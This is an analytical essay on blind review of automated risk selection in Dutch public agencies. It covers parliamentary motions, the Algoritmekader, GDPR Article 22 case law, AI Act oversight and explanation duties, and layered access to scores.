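Van Nispen (2025), in *Motie van het lid Van Nispen*, noted the risk that selection tools discriminate, directly or indirectly. He argued that agencies could prevent this, and avoid basing decisions solely on profiling, if officials judged selected cases without knowing what had triggered the selection. He asked the government to apply this method where it could, promote it for every selection tool in the public sector, and report back before the end of the year. Officials were also to presume innocence.

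Blind review prevents less discrimination than this implies. Suppose a model selects 200 people from one group and 100 from another of the same size, and none of them has done anything wrong. A perfectly fair official clears all 300, but the first group has still gone through twice as many examinations. Hiding the trigger can keep officials from adding to that difference, but it can't reverse the difference the selection has already caused.

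It is also unclear how much an official may know before a review stops being blind. Van Nispen wrote of officials who do not know what triggered the selection. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) gives a stricter definition in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), under which officials do not know that they are handling the file because of risk selection.

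| What the official knows | Blind under the motion? | Blind under the ministry's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about why the file arrived | Yes | Yes |
| A model selected the file, but not why | Yes | No |
| The score, but not the reasons for it | Arguable | No |

The middle row seems to describe the officials at Toeslagen, the childcare-benefit office. Read literally, the motion would count their work as blind review. But Toeslagen did not presume applicants innocent, since it could withhold a payment before an official had looked at the application. An agency that adopted only the blind-review half of Van Nispen's proposal could therefore still withhold payments before review, which was one of the worst features of the Toeslagen system.

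The ministry's definition is harder to meet, because officials must also receive files that the model did not select. If a team knows it handles only files the model selected, hiding the score does not make the review blind. UWV, the unemployment agency, therefore adds randomly selected files.

### From motion to guideline

A motion does not legally bind the Dutch government. On 3 October 2025 Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible, told parliament that the ministry had responded to this one by adding blind review to the Algoritmekader, the national Algorithm Framework. The framework sets out the legal requirements for algorithms in government and ways to meet them. Its September 2025 version has a new page on automated risk selection.

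The guideline on that page requires agencies to ensure that the selection does not influence how an official assesses the file. They can do this through blind review, or they can show officials the selection and follow the guidance on meaningful human intervention that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published in July 2025. According to the Ministerie van BZK, some agencies already review blind, but this won't always be possible because an agency may want the official to check the selection. Each agency has to decide for itself.

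The authority advises agencies to think about how they present a model's output, test different versions and monitor what happens. Van Marum gave the example of a neutrally worded selection with extra questions that prompt officials to investigate for themselves. In the invented housing claim, the screen might ask when the claimant posted the form and when the agency registered it, instead of displaying "high risk: reported late". An official who answered both questions would find the mail room's mistake.

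That example works because whoever wrote the questions anticipated the error. The evidence is less encouraging for errors that nobody anticipated. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who had read a warning about errors checked more but did not choose better applicants. The advice to test different versions is therefore the most useful part of the guidance, though it would be hard for an agency that has never measured how its staff use a score to follow.

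Van Marum also wrote that a selection by itself gives no information about an individual case, so officials should not treat it as evidence of fraud. The claim about information is too strong, because a selected file in the invented UWV pile had a 20% chance of containing a problem, compared with 5% for a random file. The rule about evidence still makes sense, since an agency should not fine someone on the ground that similar people often make mistakes. But if officials may not use the selection as evidence, most of them lose little by not knowing about it, so Van Marum's reasoning supports blind review more strongly than the guideline does.

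The same page of the framework covers documentation, following a motion by three other members of parliament. Agencies should record why they built a model, how they justified the data and selection criteria, and what safeguards they put in place. A second *Motie van het lid Van Nispen* (2025), from the same day, argues that without clear documentation it is hardly possible to establish how far human intervention was meaningful. Blind review needs documentation too, because an outsider can't confirm an agency's claim that its officials never see the score without a record of what was on those officials' screens.

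### What agencies told researchers

The government could also draw on a study of current practice, which the research firm Pro Facto completed in December 2025 with the consultancy Hooghiemstra en Partners. For the study, Drouen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 86 public service bodies and received 36 complete responses (42%). They describe the survey results as indicative because so few replied. They also held group interviews with eleven bodies. They left out municipalities because only one responded to their call, so the study covers no local welfare models like those in Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

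Nearly all the bodies interviewed assumed that human intervention took place, pointing to the many steps between a selection and a decision. An inspector receives a case, reads the person's history and records, visits the home and imposes a fine only after establishing a violation. Because of these steps, the interviewees felt that the tool hardly affected the outcome.

More steps do not necessarily reduce the model's influence, however. An inspector who knows that a model selected a file may ask for more documents, and each one is another chance to find a mistake. If every document has a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, an inspector who requests two will find at least one error in 1 − 0.95² = 10% of files, while one who requests five will find at least one in 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. Both inspectors judge each document the same way, but the people whom the model selected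 end up with more than twice as many recorded errors.

At some agencies, employees knew the decision tree behind the selection. Others deliberately withheld it so that the people assessing whether a payment was lawful would work without prejudice. One interviewee said employees received no explanation of what the system had done, and that this fell just short of what the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens requires.

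Some interviewees were less confident that human involvement was enough. One remarked that intervention could amount to initialling a page, in which case the computer still decides. Another body now let staff choose what to do after a selection instead of following a fixed series of steps. A third had started hiring more highly educated decision staff so that they would think more critically. Hiding the score would achieve neither change. An official who cannot see the score but must follow a rigid checklist is free of the model's influence but may still be unable to reach a sensible result.

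A few bodies added random people to those the model had selected. One interviewee gave a reason unrelated to disguising the model's choices, saying that staff who see only offenders start to think people in general are inclined to offend. This would affect their judgement of every file, including unmarked ones. This reasoning suggests random files could be useful even when labelled, because officials would still see how many people have nothing wrong with their claims.

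Drouen and colleagues were struck that the agencies firmly denied any link between selection and decision without offering evidence for their denial. The researchers asked whether an official who knows that a file was selected might look at it differently or more strictly, and recommended research into the effect on staff.

Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the government's response of 12 June 2026, concludes from the study that meaningful human intervention always takes place between a selection and any decision. But the study established only that nearly all the interviewed bodies believed this about themselves. Even if an employee handles every file, the intervention is meaningful only if the employee is able and willing to depart from what the selection suggests. The ministry also warns that the study's findings do not hold for the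 public sector as a whole.

The response does not discuss blind review. In the annex, the ministry supports the research that Drouen and colleagues recommended, but it proposes no study and expects further insight to come from agencies sharing knowledge. It does plan to commission research on when a specific law for risk selection would be useful and on how agencies may use sensitive data to test for discrimination. A year after the house adopted the motion, the government had no plan to find out whether blind review changes what officials decide.

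### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The legal case for blind review rests on the word "solely" in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which forbids decisions with significant effects if they are based solely on automated processing, including profiling. National law can make exceptions if it protects the people concerned. The general Dutch exception does not cover decisions based on profiling, so an agency whose selection tool falls under the prohibition would need a specific law to keep using it.

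In 2024, the Dutch government's lawyers advised that automated risk selection could well count as automated decision-making. Their advice followed a case before the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. SCHUFA had only calculated a score, and a bank had refused the loan. In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

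Placing a bank employee between the score and the refusal does not necessarily change this, because the test is how much the score influences the employee. An agency can't measure that influence by counting how often staff agree with the model, because they may agree for good reasons. Suppose officials who see the scores stop benefits in 60 of 100 high-scoring cases. If other officials examined the same files without the scores and stopped 40, the score would account for 20 of the 60 decisions. Without that comparison, nobody could separate those 20 from the 40 that the files justified. The Court did not set a percentage at which influence becomes strong, so a judge would still have to decide whether 20 was too many.

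Benefit investigations also differ from the SCHUFA case because the bank had little information besides the score, whereas an inspector who finds an undeclared job has independent evidence. Most decisions that follow a thorough investigation are probably not "solely" automated, even if the inspector saw the score. Article 22 is a more serious problem when the person faces consequences before anyone has investigated.

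### The Dutch authority's conditions

In its advice of October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried to define what agencies may do without a specific law. They may use automated selection to check whether a case needs action, such as a request for information, as long as there is meaningful human intervention before any significant consequences. They must also check for discrimination before using the tool and regularly afterwards, ensure that the selection has no other significant effects, and tell the person concerned about the selection.

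Blind review clashes with the authority's condition that the official understand the selection and check the assumption behind it. Two state secretaries repeated this condition to Van Nispen in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken, 2025), six weeks after he proposed that officials should not know the assumption.

How much trouble this causes for blind review depends on the purpose of the authority's conditions. Drouen and colleagues present them as conditions that keep a tool outside Article 22. If that is right, an official who doesn't know enough about the selection could bring the agency under the prohibition. The state secretaries, by contrast, told parliament that the conditions are safeguards for tools that Article 22 does not cover. On that reading, an agency that reviews blind might fail to provide a safeguard, but that would not make its decisions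 automated. The state secretaries' reading has a weakness, though, because whether Article 22 applies depends partly on whether there is meaningful intervention.

Legal scholars have criticised the advice on other grounds. Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani, whose article Drouen and colleagues discuss, think the authority is undecided about whether a selection is itself a decision. In their view, the case law best supports treating it as one whenever it significantly affects the person. Çapkurt adds that an investigation may count as an automated decision if the agency starts it only because of a profiling result. The authority replied that its advice was about income-tax assessments and was not a commentary on the SCHUFA ruling.

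If these critics are right, blind review comes too late. An unannounced home visit is no less automated because an official reads an unmarked file afterwards. The agency would need someone to look at the file before the visit. That person could also work blind, and would then have to find a reason for the visit in the file. This would protect claimants well, but the agency would miss any cases in which only the model had detected the problem.

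### What blind review proves, and what it prevents

Hiding scores gives an agency a considerable advantage on the question the Court asked in the SCHUFA case, because a caseworker cannot draw strongly on a score they have never seen. The agency can use its access records to show that caseworkers did not see the scores. If it displayed them, it would have to show that the scores did not unduly influence staff, and caseworkers' own assurances are weak evidence against anchoring. Caseworkers who cannot see the scores may still be suspicious of every case the algorithm selected.

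The legal argument also concerns whether a caseworker who cannot see the score can overrule the system. The state secretaries cited criteria from a working party of European data protection authorities. These require the person who intervenes to have the power to change the decision, make more than a token gesture and take all relevant data into account. A caseworker can meet the first two without seeing the score. Whether the score is relevant data is debatable, but if selection is no evidence about an individual, as Van Marum argued, leaving the score out does not make the assessment incomplete.

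In the housing claim, a caseworker who spots the mail room's mistake and closes the case has in effect overruled the model without knowing what its selection was based on. But if the wrong date stays in the model's data, the model may select the same claimant again, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers repeated selection a potentially significant effect.

The caseworker's ignorance is a more serious problem when the selection does more than send them a file. For example, a caseworker cannot lift a payment block they do not know about, and closing the file does not remove a "high risk" label that the selection left in another department's records. Blind review can therefore be meaningful intervention only if the agency ensures that the selection has no such side effects, or gives someone else the job of undoing them.

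The tax authority's rules show how an agency might divide knowledge of a selection tool's indicators among its staff. The Belastingdienst (2023) safeguards for these tools require at least a developer, an employee who knows the work process and a lawyer to agree on the indicators in each tool. The director responsible for the selections, or that director's staff, must know the indicators. Other employees can ask for them if their work requires it, for example for quality control or answering to politicians. The safeguards do not cover the examination of a selected tax return, so they do not specify whether the examining official should see the indicators.

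An agency could let caseworkers decide blind and have quality controllers, who do see the indicators, check in a sample of files whether the assumption behind the selection was correct. The controllers would catch the mail room's delays if the delays affected enough claims. But this might not satisfy the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which requires the official handling the case to know and check the assumption. It would fit the authority's wording better if that official recorded a judgement before seeing the reason for the selection, then tested the assumption before the decision took effect. However, the score could sway the official at that point, so the agency could no longer easily prove that nobody had relied on it.

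### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them properly. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in a particular case. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

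The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's entitlement to essential public benefits, and granting, reducing or reclaiming those benefits. The interior ministry's digital department, the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie, acknowledges in *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren* (2025) that selection tools can fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But most of the bodies that Drouen and colleagues consulted said that they did not use selection as part of an AI system, and many described their tools as simple decision trees. A tree that software learned from past cases probably still falls within the Act, though a set of rules that officials wrote by hand may fall outside it.

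A caseworker who reviews blind cannot be the overseer described in Article 14, because an overseer must be able to interpret the system's output and the caseworker never sees it. But the article does not require every official who handles a file to be an overseer. An agency could give that role to analysts who see the scores and have the power to withdraw selections. If the system selected 200 files because of the same registration error, an analyst could remove them before a caseworker opened any.

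The analysts would have trouble using their power to reverse the output in a particular case. If a model selects 3,000 files a month and an analyst needs ten minutes for each, reading them all takes 500 hours, or more than three analysts working full time. Most individual corrections would come from caseworkers who close files without knowing that they are departing from a model's output. It is unclear from Article 14 whether that counts as human oversight. An agency would be more likely to meet the requirement if caseworkers could refer an unusual file to an analyst, who would look up why the model had selected it.

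Article 14 is less strict than blind review in one respect. It requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not prevent it. An agency that trained its staff and showed them every score could comply with this part of the article even if the scores continued to influence decisions.

The start date for these duties has shifted. In a November 2025 letter, the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie used the original timetable, under which new high-risk systems had to comply from 2 August 2026 and all of them from 2030. Five days later, the European Commission proposed a postponement. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the category that includes public benefits. On that timetable, Article 14 would not yet apply to a new benefit-selection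 model in December 2026. Public bodies have until August 2030 for systems already in use by the starting date, unless someone significantly changes the design before then.

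## Explaining a selection to the person concerned, auditors and courts

A caseworker who reviews an unmarked file can explain the decision but not why the file was selected. If the claimant, an auditor or a judge asks about the selection, someone else has to answer.

In the invented housing-benefit claim, the mail room registered a form late, which added 25 points and pushed the score to 42, just above the threshold of 40. Suppose the caseworker also overlooks the postmark, concludes that the claimant reported the income late and reclaims €300. The same clerical error has then caused both the selection and the decision. Only the selection team, which runs the model, can see the score and the reasons for it.

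| Stage | What the claimant wants to know | Who holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision letter | Whether a model selected the claim | The selection team |
| Question to the caseworker | Why the agency wants €300 back | The caseworker |
| | Why the agency examined the claim at all | The selection team |
| Access request | Which data the model used, and the score | The selection team |
| Objection | Whether the decision and the selection were right | The objections official, with the file and the selection record |
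| Court case | Whether the agency's account is true | The judge, if the agency kept the record |

### The decision letter and the telephone call

In February 2025, two members of the Dutch lower house, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, asked the government to tell people whenever automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. Their motion, in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, also asked that letters mention the selection clearly and explain how to object or complain. The house adopted it two weeks later.

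The Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie gave the government's answer that November. It wrote that when a check for irregularities leads to a decision, the decision must state that risk selection was the reason for the check. Preferably, the decision also explains what part the selection played and refers to general information, such as an entry in the algorithm register. This would be a change for some agencies. The *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a 2024 consultation paper by the justice and interior ministries, reports that the social insurance agency SVB listed its algorithms in a register but did not explicitly mention them in letters.

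A letter of this kind would tell the claimant that a model selected the claim, but not that a registration date led to the selection. The department thinks personal explanations may be possible in the longer term. To provide them, agencies would have to pass details from the algorithm to their other systems and put them into simple words, and the state secretary could not say whether this was feasible.

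The duty also does not cover people whom the agency examines without making a decision about them. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 UWV files, employees found nothing wrong in 845, and many of the people in those files might never learn that a model had selected them.

Random additions complicate the letter further. In that pile, 15 of the 155 people with a problem had been added at random, so it would be false to tell them they were selected for risk. The caseworker cannot write the correct reason without learning which files the model picked, but the software could add it after the caseworker has finished.

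When the claimant telephones, the caseworker can explain the €300. If the claimant mentions the posting date, the caseworker can reopen the file, find the postmark and withdraw the demand without seeing the score. But if the claimant asks "why me?", the caseworker can only say "I don't know". Officials at Toeslagen, the childcare-benefit office, would have had to give the same answer. An agency that deliberately hides scores should let the caseworker forward the question to the selection team, which can answer the claimant directly.

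### The access request

Article 15 of the GDPR also gives claimants the right to access the personal data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled on what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit-scoring company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, rated her a poor risk. The scoring company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment accepted that the company had done enough, so she went back to court.

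An expert appointed in the new case listed what the customer needed, including the data, the formula, the value she had been given for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify all this, the company would also have to supply the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that people are entitled to a concise and understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of the model doesn't excuse the company from meeting it. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like this one, it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

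In the housing claim, such an explanation could be a single sentence: if the agency had registered the form three weeks earlier, the score would have been 17 and the model would not have selected the claim. The claimant would then know to look for proof of posting. But the agency could just as truthfully write that a longer job history would have prevented the selection, since 42 − 15 = 27. That sentence would not help the claimant find the error. For a claim with 95 points, perhaps no single change would bring the score below 40. A list of all the data that raised the score would be a safer explanation than one chosen example.

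The ruling applies only to automated decisions under Article 22, however, so blind review can work against the claimant. If the agency can prove that the caseworker never saw the score, it can more easily show that a person took the decision, but this also weakens the claimant's right to an explanation of the score. The Dutch government already takes the view that the GDPR creates no special duty to explain a risk selection if meaningful human intervention follows.

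The claimant still has the ordinary right of access. The Court held that this right lets people check whether data about them are correct, and that the Austrian customer could use it to obtain the profile the phone operator had relied on. By the same reasoning, the housing claimant could probably obtain the registered date and the score of 42, even if the agency did not have to explain how the date affected the score. The date alone would reveal the mail room's mistake.

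### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act contains three further duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, and each has conditions that may exclude mere selection.

| Duty | What the agency must do | Why it might not apply to a selection |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | The tool is not a high-risk AI system |
| Notice | Tell people that they are subject to the system | The tool does not help to make decisions about people |
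| Explanation | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No decision with significant effects rests on the output |

The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the housing claim if the model selected it in January, the agency reclaimed the money in March and the agency rejected the objection in September. The agency could have deleted the log in July, before it rejected the objection. Automatic logs may also omit what appeared on the caseworker's screen.

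The duty to give notice is broader than the Dutch one in one respect. It covers systems that "assist in making decisions" about people, in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, even if no decision goes against them. An agency could put the notice on the application form, so that all applicants receive it, including those the model never selects. The caseworker would then learn nothing from the notice about a particular file.

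The right to an explanation is narrower. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies only if the organisation took the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide a right to an explanation.

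Blind review may therefore fall outside both laws' explanation requirements. The GDPR requires an explanation when a machine in effect decides, and the AI Act requires one when a person decides on the basis of a machine's output. If the caseworker has never seen the output, arguably neither condition is met. The claimant could reply that the decision does rest on the model's output in a wider sense, because nobody would have opened the file without it, and the wording allows both readings.

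Simple rule-based tools may fall outside these duties, although the Dutch ministries' consultation paper notes that such systems have also had unwanted effects. A developer can also claim an exemption if it concludes that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it would not help most agencies that score individual claimants.

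For now, when the rules take effect matters more than these conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), adopted in July, finalised the postponement of the high-risk classification to 2 December 2027. The article on explanations was not postponed, but it depends on that classification, so a housing-benefit claimant can hardly rely on it in December 2026.

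### Objection and court

The claimant's objection goes to an official who reconsiders the €300. That official needs the file to find the postmark, and the selection record to see that the same wrong date caused the claim to be selected for review. Reading the file first would keep the score from influencing the reconsideration.

If the agency rejects the objection, a judge must be able to test its account. The Dutch ministries' consultation paper describes two rulings on AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen deposits. In 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that people who cannot check a program's data and assumptions may face the authority on unequal terms. It ordered the authority to publish the data, choices and assumptions in full without being asked. In 2018 it required authorities to supply the inputs for the particular case without being asked, and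 standard data on request. A judge can demand the inputs if necessary.

An agency that reviews blind could argue that these rulings don't apply to its selection model, because the nitrogen calculations were a ground for the decisions, whereas the ground for reclaiming €300 is the late form. Two other positions in the consultation paper count against this argument. In its 2020 ruling on SyRI, a government profiling system, a court in The Hague found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights maintains that if a decision could not have come about without an algorithm, its reasons are inadequate unless they mention the algorithm. Taken literally, that would include the housing decision.

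The selection may matter less to the judge than to the claimant. If the postmark shows that the form was on time, the demand for €300 fails regardless of how the agency chose the claim. The case is harder if the caseworker opens the file because of the wrong date and correctly finds an undeclared partner. A clerical error in the selection seems a weak reason to overturn a correct finding. A discriminatory indicator would be a stronger reason, but the claimant can raise it only if they can find out about it.

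Secrecy need not prevent a judge from examining the model. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had invoked trade secrets, and Austrian law normally denied people access to information that would reveal such secrets. The Court of Justice rejected this general exclusion. A company that considers information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores that the expert wanted for comparison. An agency that bought its model therefore could not refuse access simply by citing its supplier's trade secrets, at least for decisions under Article 22.

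Judges also need to understand the information they receive. *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie, 2025), a summary of sixteen consultation responses, reports that the Dutch Council for the Judiciary wonders whether an independent investigating judge with AI expertise would help. The Council wants research before anyone creates the role.

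### Publishing the indicators

Members of parliament have also asked the government to be open with everyone, not just the people selected. In February 2025, the house debated a request for each ministry to plan the registration of its high-impact algorithms. Ergin, a member, said that only 4% of algorithms were in the national register. In May, Van Nispen complained that the government had not published selection tools as the house had requested, and repeated the request for all algorithms that might use risk profiling.

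The government encourages publication, but an agency may withhold an algorithm or leave out indicators that people could manipulate if it can justify doing so. Ergin had also proposed a list of algorithms whose selections affect people before any meaningful human intervention. The state secretary advised against that motion, arguing that filling the register already met the request.

People could manipulate their scores if the agency published how the model calculates them. Suppose someone who hides a second job scores 42. If the agency publishes that late reporting adds 25 points, that person can send in every form on time, lower their score to 17 and avoid the check.

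Disclosing some indicators carries a greater risk of gaming than disclosing others. People can't change their children's ages. Honest claimants who start reporting on time because they have read the list are doing what the agency wants. The argument for secrecy is strongest for indicators that people can easily change without doing anything the agency wants, such as how often they email the city, which Rotterdam's model used.

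Random additions limit what a cheat can gain. In the UWV example, the agency examined 300 of the 10,000 people whom the model had not selected, so someone who stayed below the threshold still had a 3% chance of an examination. The random files could also reveal widespread gaming. If their hit rate rose from 5% one year to 10% the next, the agency would have reason to suspect that people had learned to avoid being selected by the model, though a rise to 7% could easily be chance.

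Auditors can examine the whole model in confidence, including any indicators that have to stay secret from claimants. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights wants an independent and binding human-rights review before an agency uses any algorithm that truly cannot be made public. The July 2026 regulation lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority for the documentation that the AI Act requires. The authority must request it from the developer or the agency if necessary. The regulation also permits developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. That could make it easier to test a selection model for discrimination, although the regulation does not require anyone to do so.

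Confidential audits can detect faults that affect many people without helping anyone game the model. They are much less useful for the housing claimant, because one form that the mail room registered late would not be noticeable in a year's totals. That claimant needs an individual explanation, which reveals something about the model. If every letter listed exact points, a few claimants who compared letters could reconstruct much of the scorecard. A sentence about earlier registration reveals that the date matters, but not the 25 points or the threshold.

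### Layered access

An agency can meet most of these demands by controlling who sees which information and when. When the model selects a file, the software logs the data used, the score for each feature, the total, the threshold and the model version. When a file is added at random, the software logs the draw. The caseworker receives only the file and records a conclusion with reasons. The software then locks that record, and the selection team compares the reasons for the selection with the caseworker's findings before the agency sends its decision.

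In the housing claim, the team would see 25 points for lateness next to a finding that the claimant reported late. Both depend on the same date, so someone should check the postmark before the agency reclaims anything. The team could send the file back with a question about the date, without mentioning the score.

Caseworkers can also help to correct the model without seeing its output. Suppose the caseworker does notice the postmark and enters the right date. The software can then recalculate the score, which falls from 42 to 17, and alert the selection team to the wrong selection. The caseworker does not need to know that the date affected the score. Correcting the date would also prevent the claimant from being selected again because of the old one.

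The extra work is manageable if the team concentrates on decisions against claimants. For 1,000 files with 155 findings, ten minutes per finding comes to about 26 hours. Adding a sample of 100 cleared files, to catch wrong selections that did not lead to a decision, brings the total to about 42 hours, compared with 167 hours for checking every file.

The Dutch government is developing a standard for logging how agencies process each person's data, and is considering giving people access to the log. If a selection appeared there immediately, the claimant might mention it to the caseworker before the caseworker had reached a conclusion. To prevent this, the agency could release the entry only after it had recorded the caseworker's judgement. People with no finding against them would first learn of the selection from that entry.

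Under this design, the selection team would check its own model and control the evidence about it. Auditors therefore need direct access to the log, and the team should not be able to change past entries. The design also leaves the conflict with the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's conditions unresolved.

### Who answers for a wrong selection

Dividing the information this way could let everyone deny responsibility. The caseworker did not know why the claim was in the pile, the selection team did not reclaim the €300, and the mail room never assessed the claim. The Austrian customer faced a similar division between the phone operator that refused the contract and the credit company that calculated the score.

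A benefit claimant should not have to work out which department made the mistake. The agency runs the model, holds the data and takes the decision in its own name, so it should answer to the claimant for all three. Which department knew what matters only for how the agency follows up internally.

Responsibility here should depend on what each person could have known. The caseworker could see the postmark and should answer for overlooking it, but not for the use of job history as an indicator. The manager in charge of selection should answer for the indicators, the threshold and the checks on the model. The Dutch tax authority requires the director responsible for selections, or their staff, to know the indicators, so there is at least someone who can be asked about them. The mail room's manager should answer for the wrong date, and the log would show how many other claims the same delay affected.

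A wrong selection is easiest to ignore when it leads to no decision. If the caseworker had noticed the postmark and closed the file, the claimant would have had no decision to object to, even if they had spent an afternoon collecting payslips. They could complain, but only if they learned of the selection. An agency can use its recalculated scores to count wrong selections without waiting for complaints.

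Hidden scores can also be used unfairly against caseworkers. Suppose a caseworker closes a file that the model scored at 95, and the agency discovers fraud a year later. A manager who looks up the score may think the caseworker missed an obvious case. The log would show that the caseworker never saw the score, so the manager should judge the work by what was in the file.
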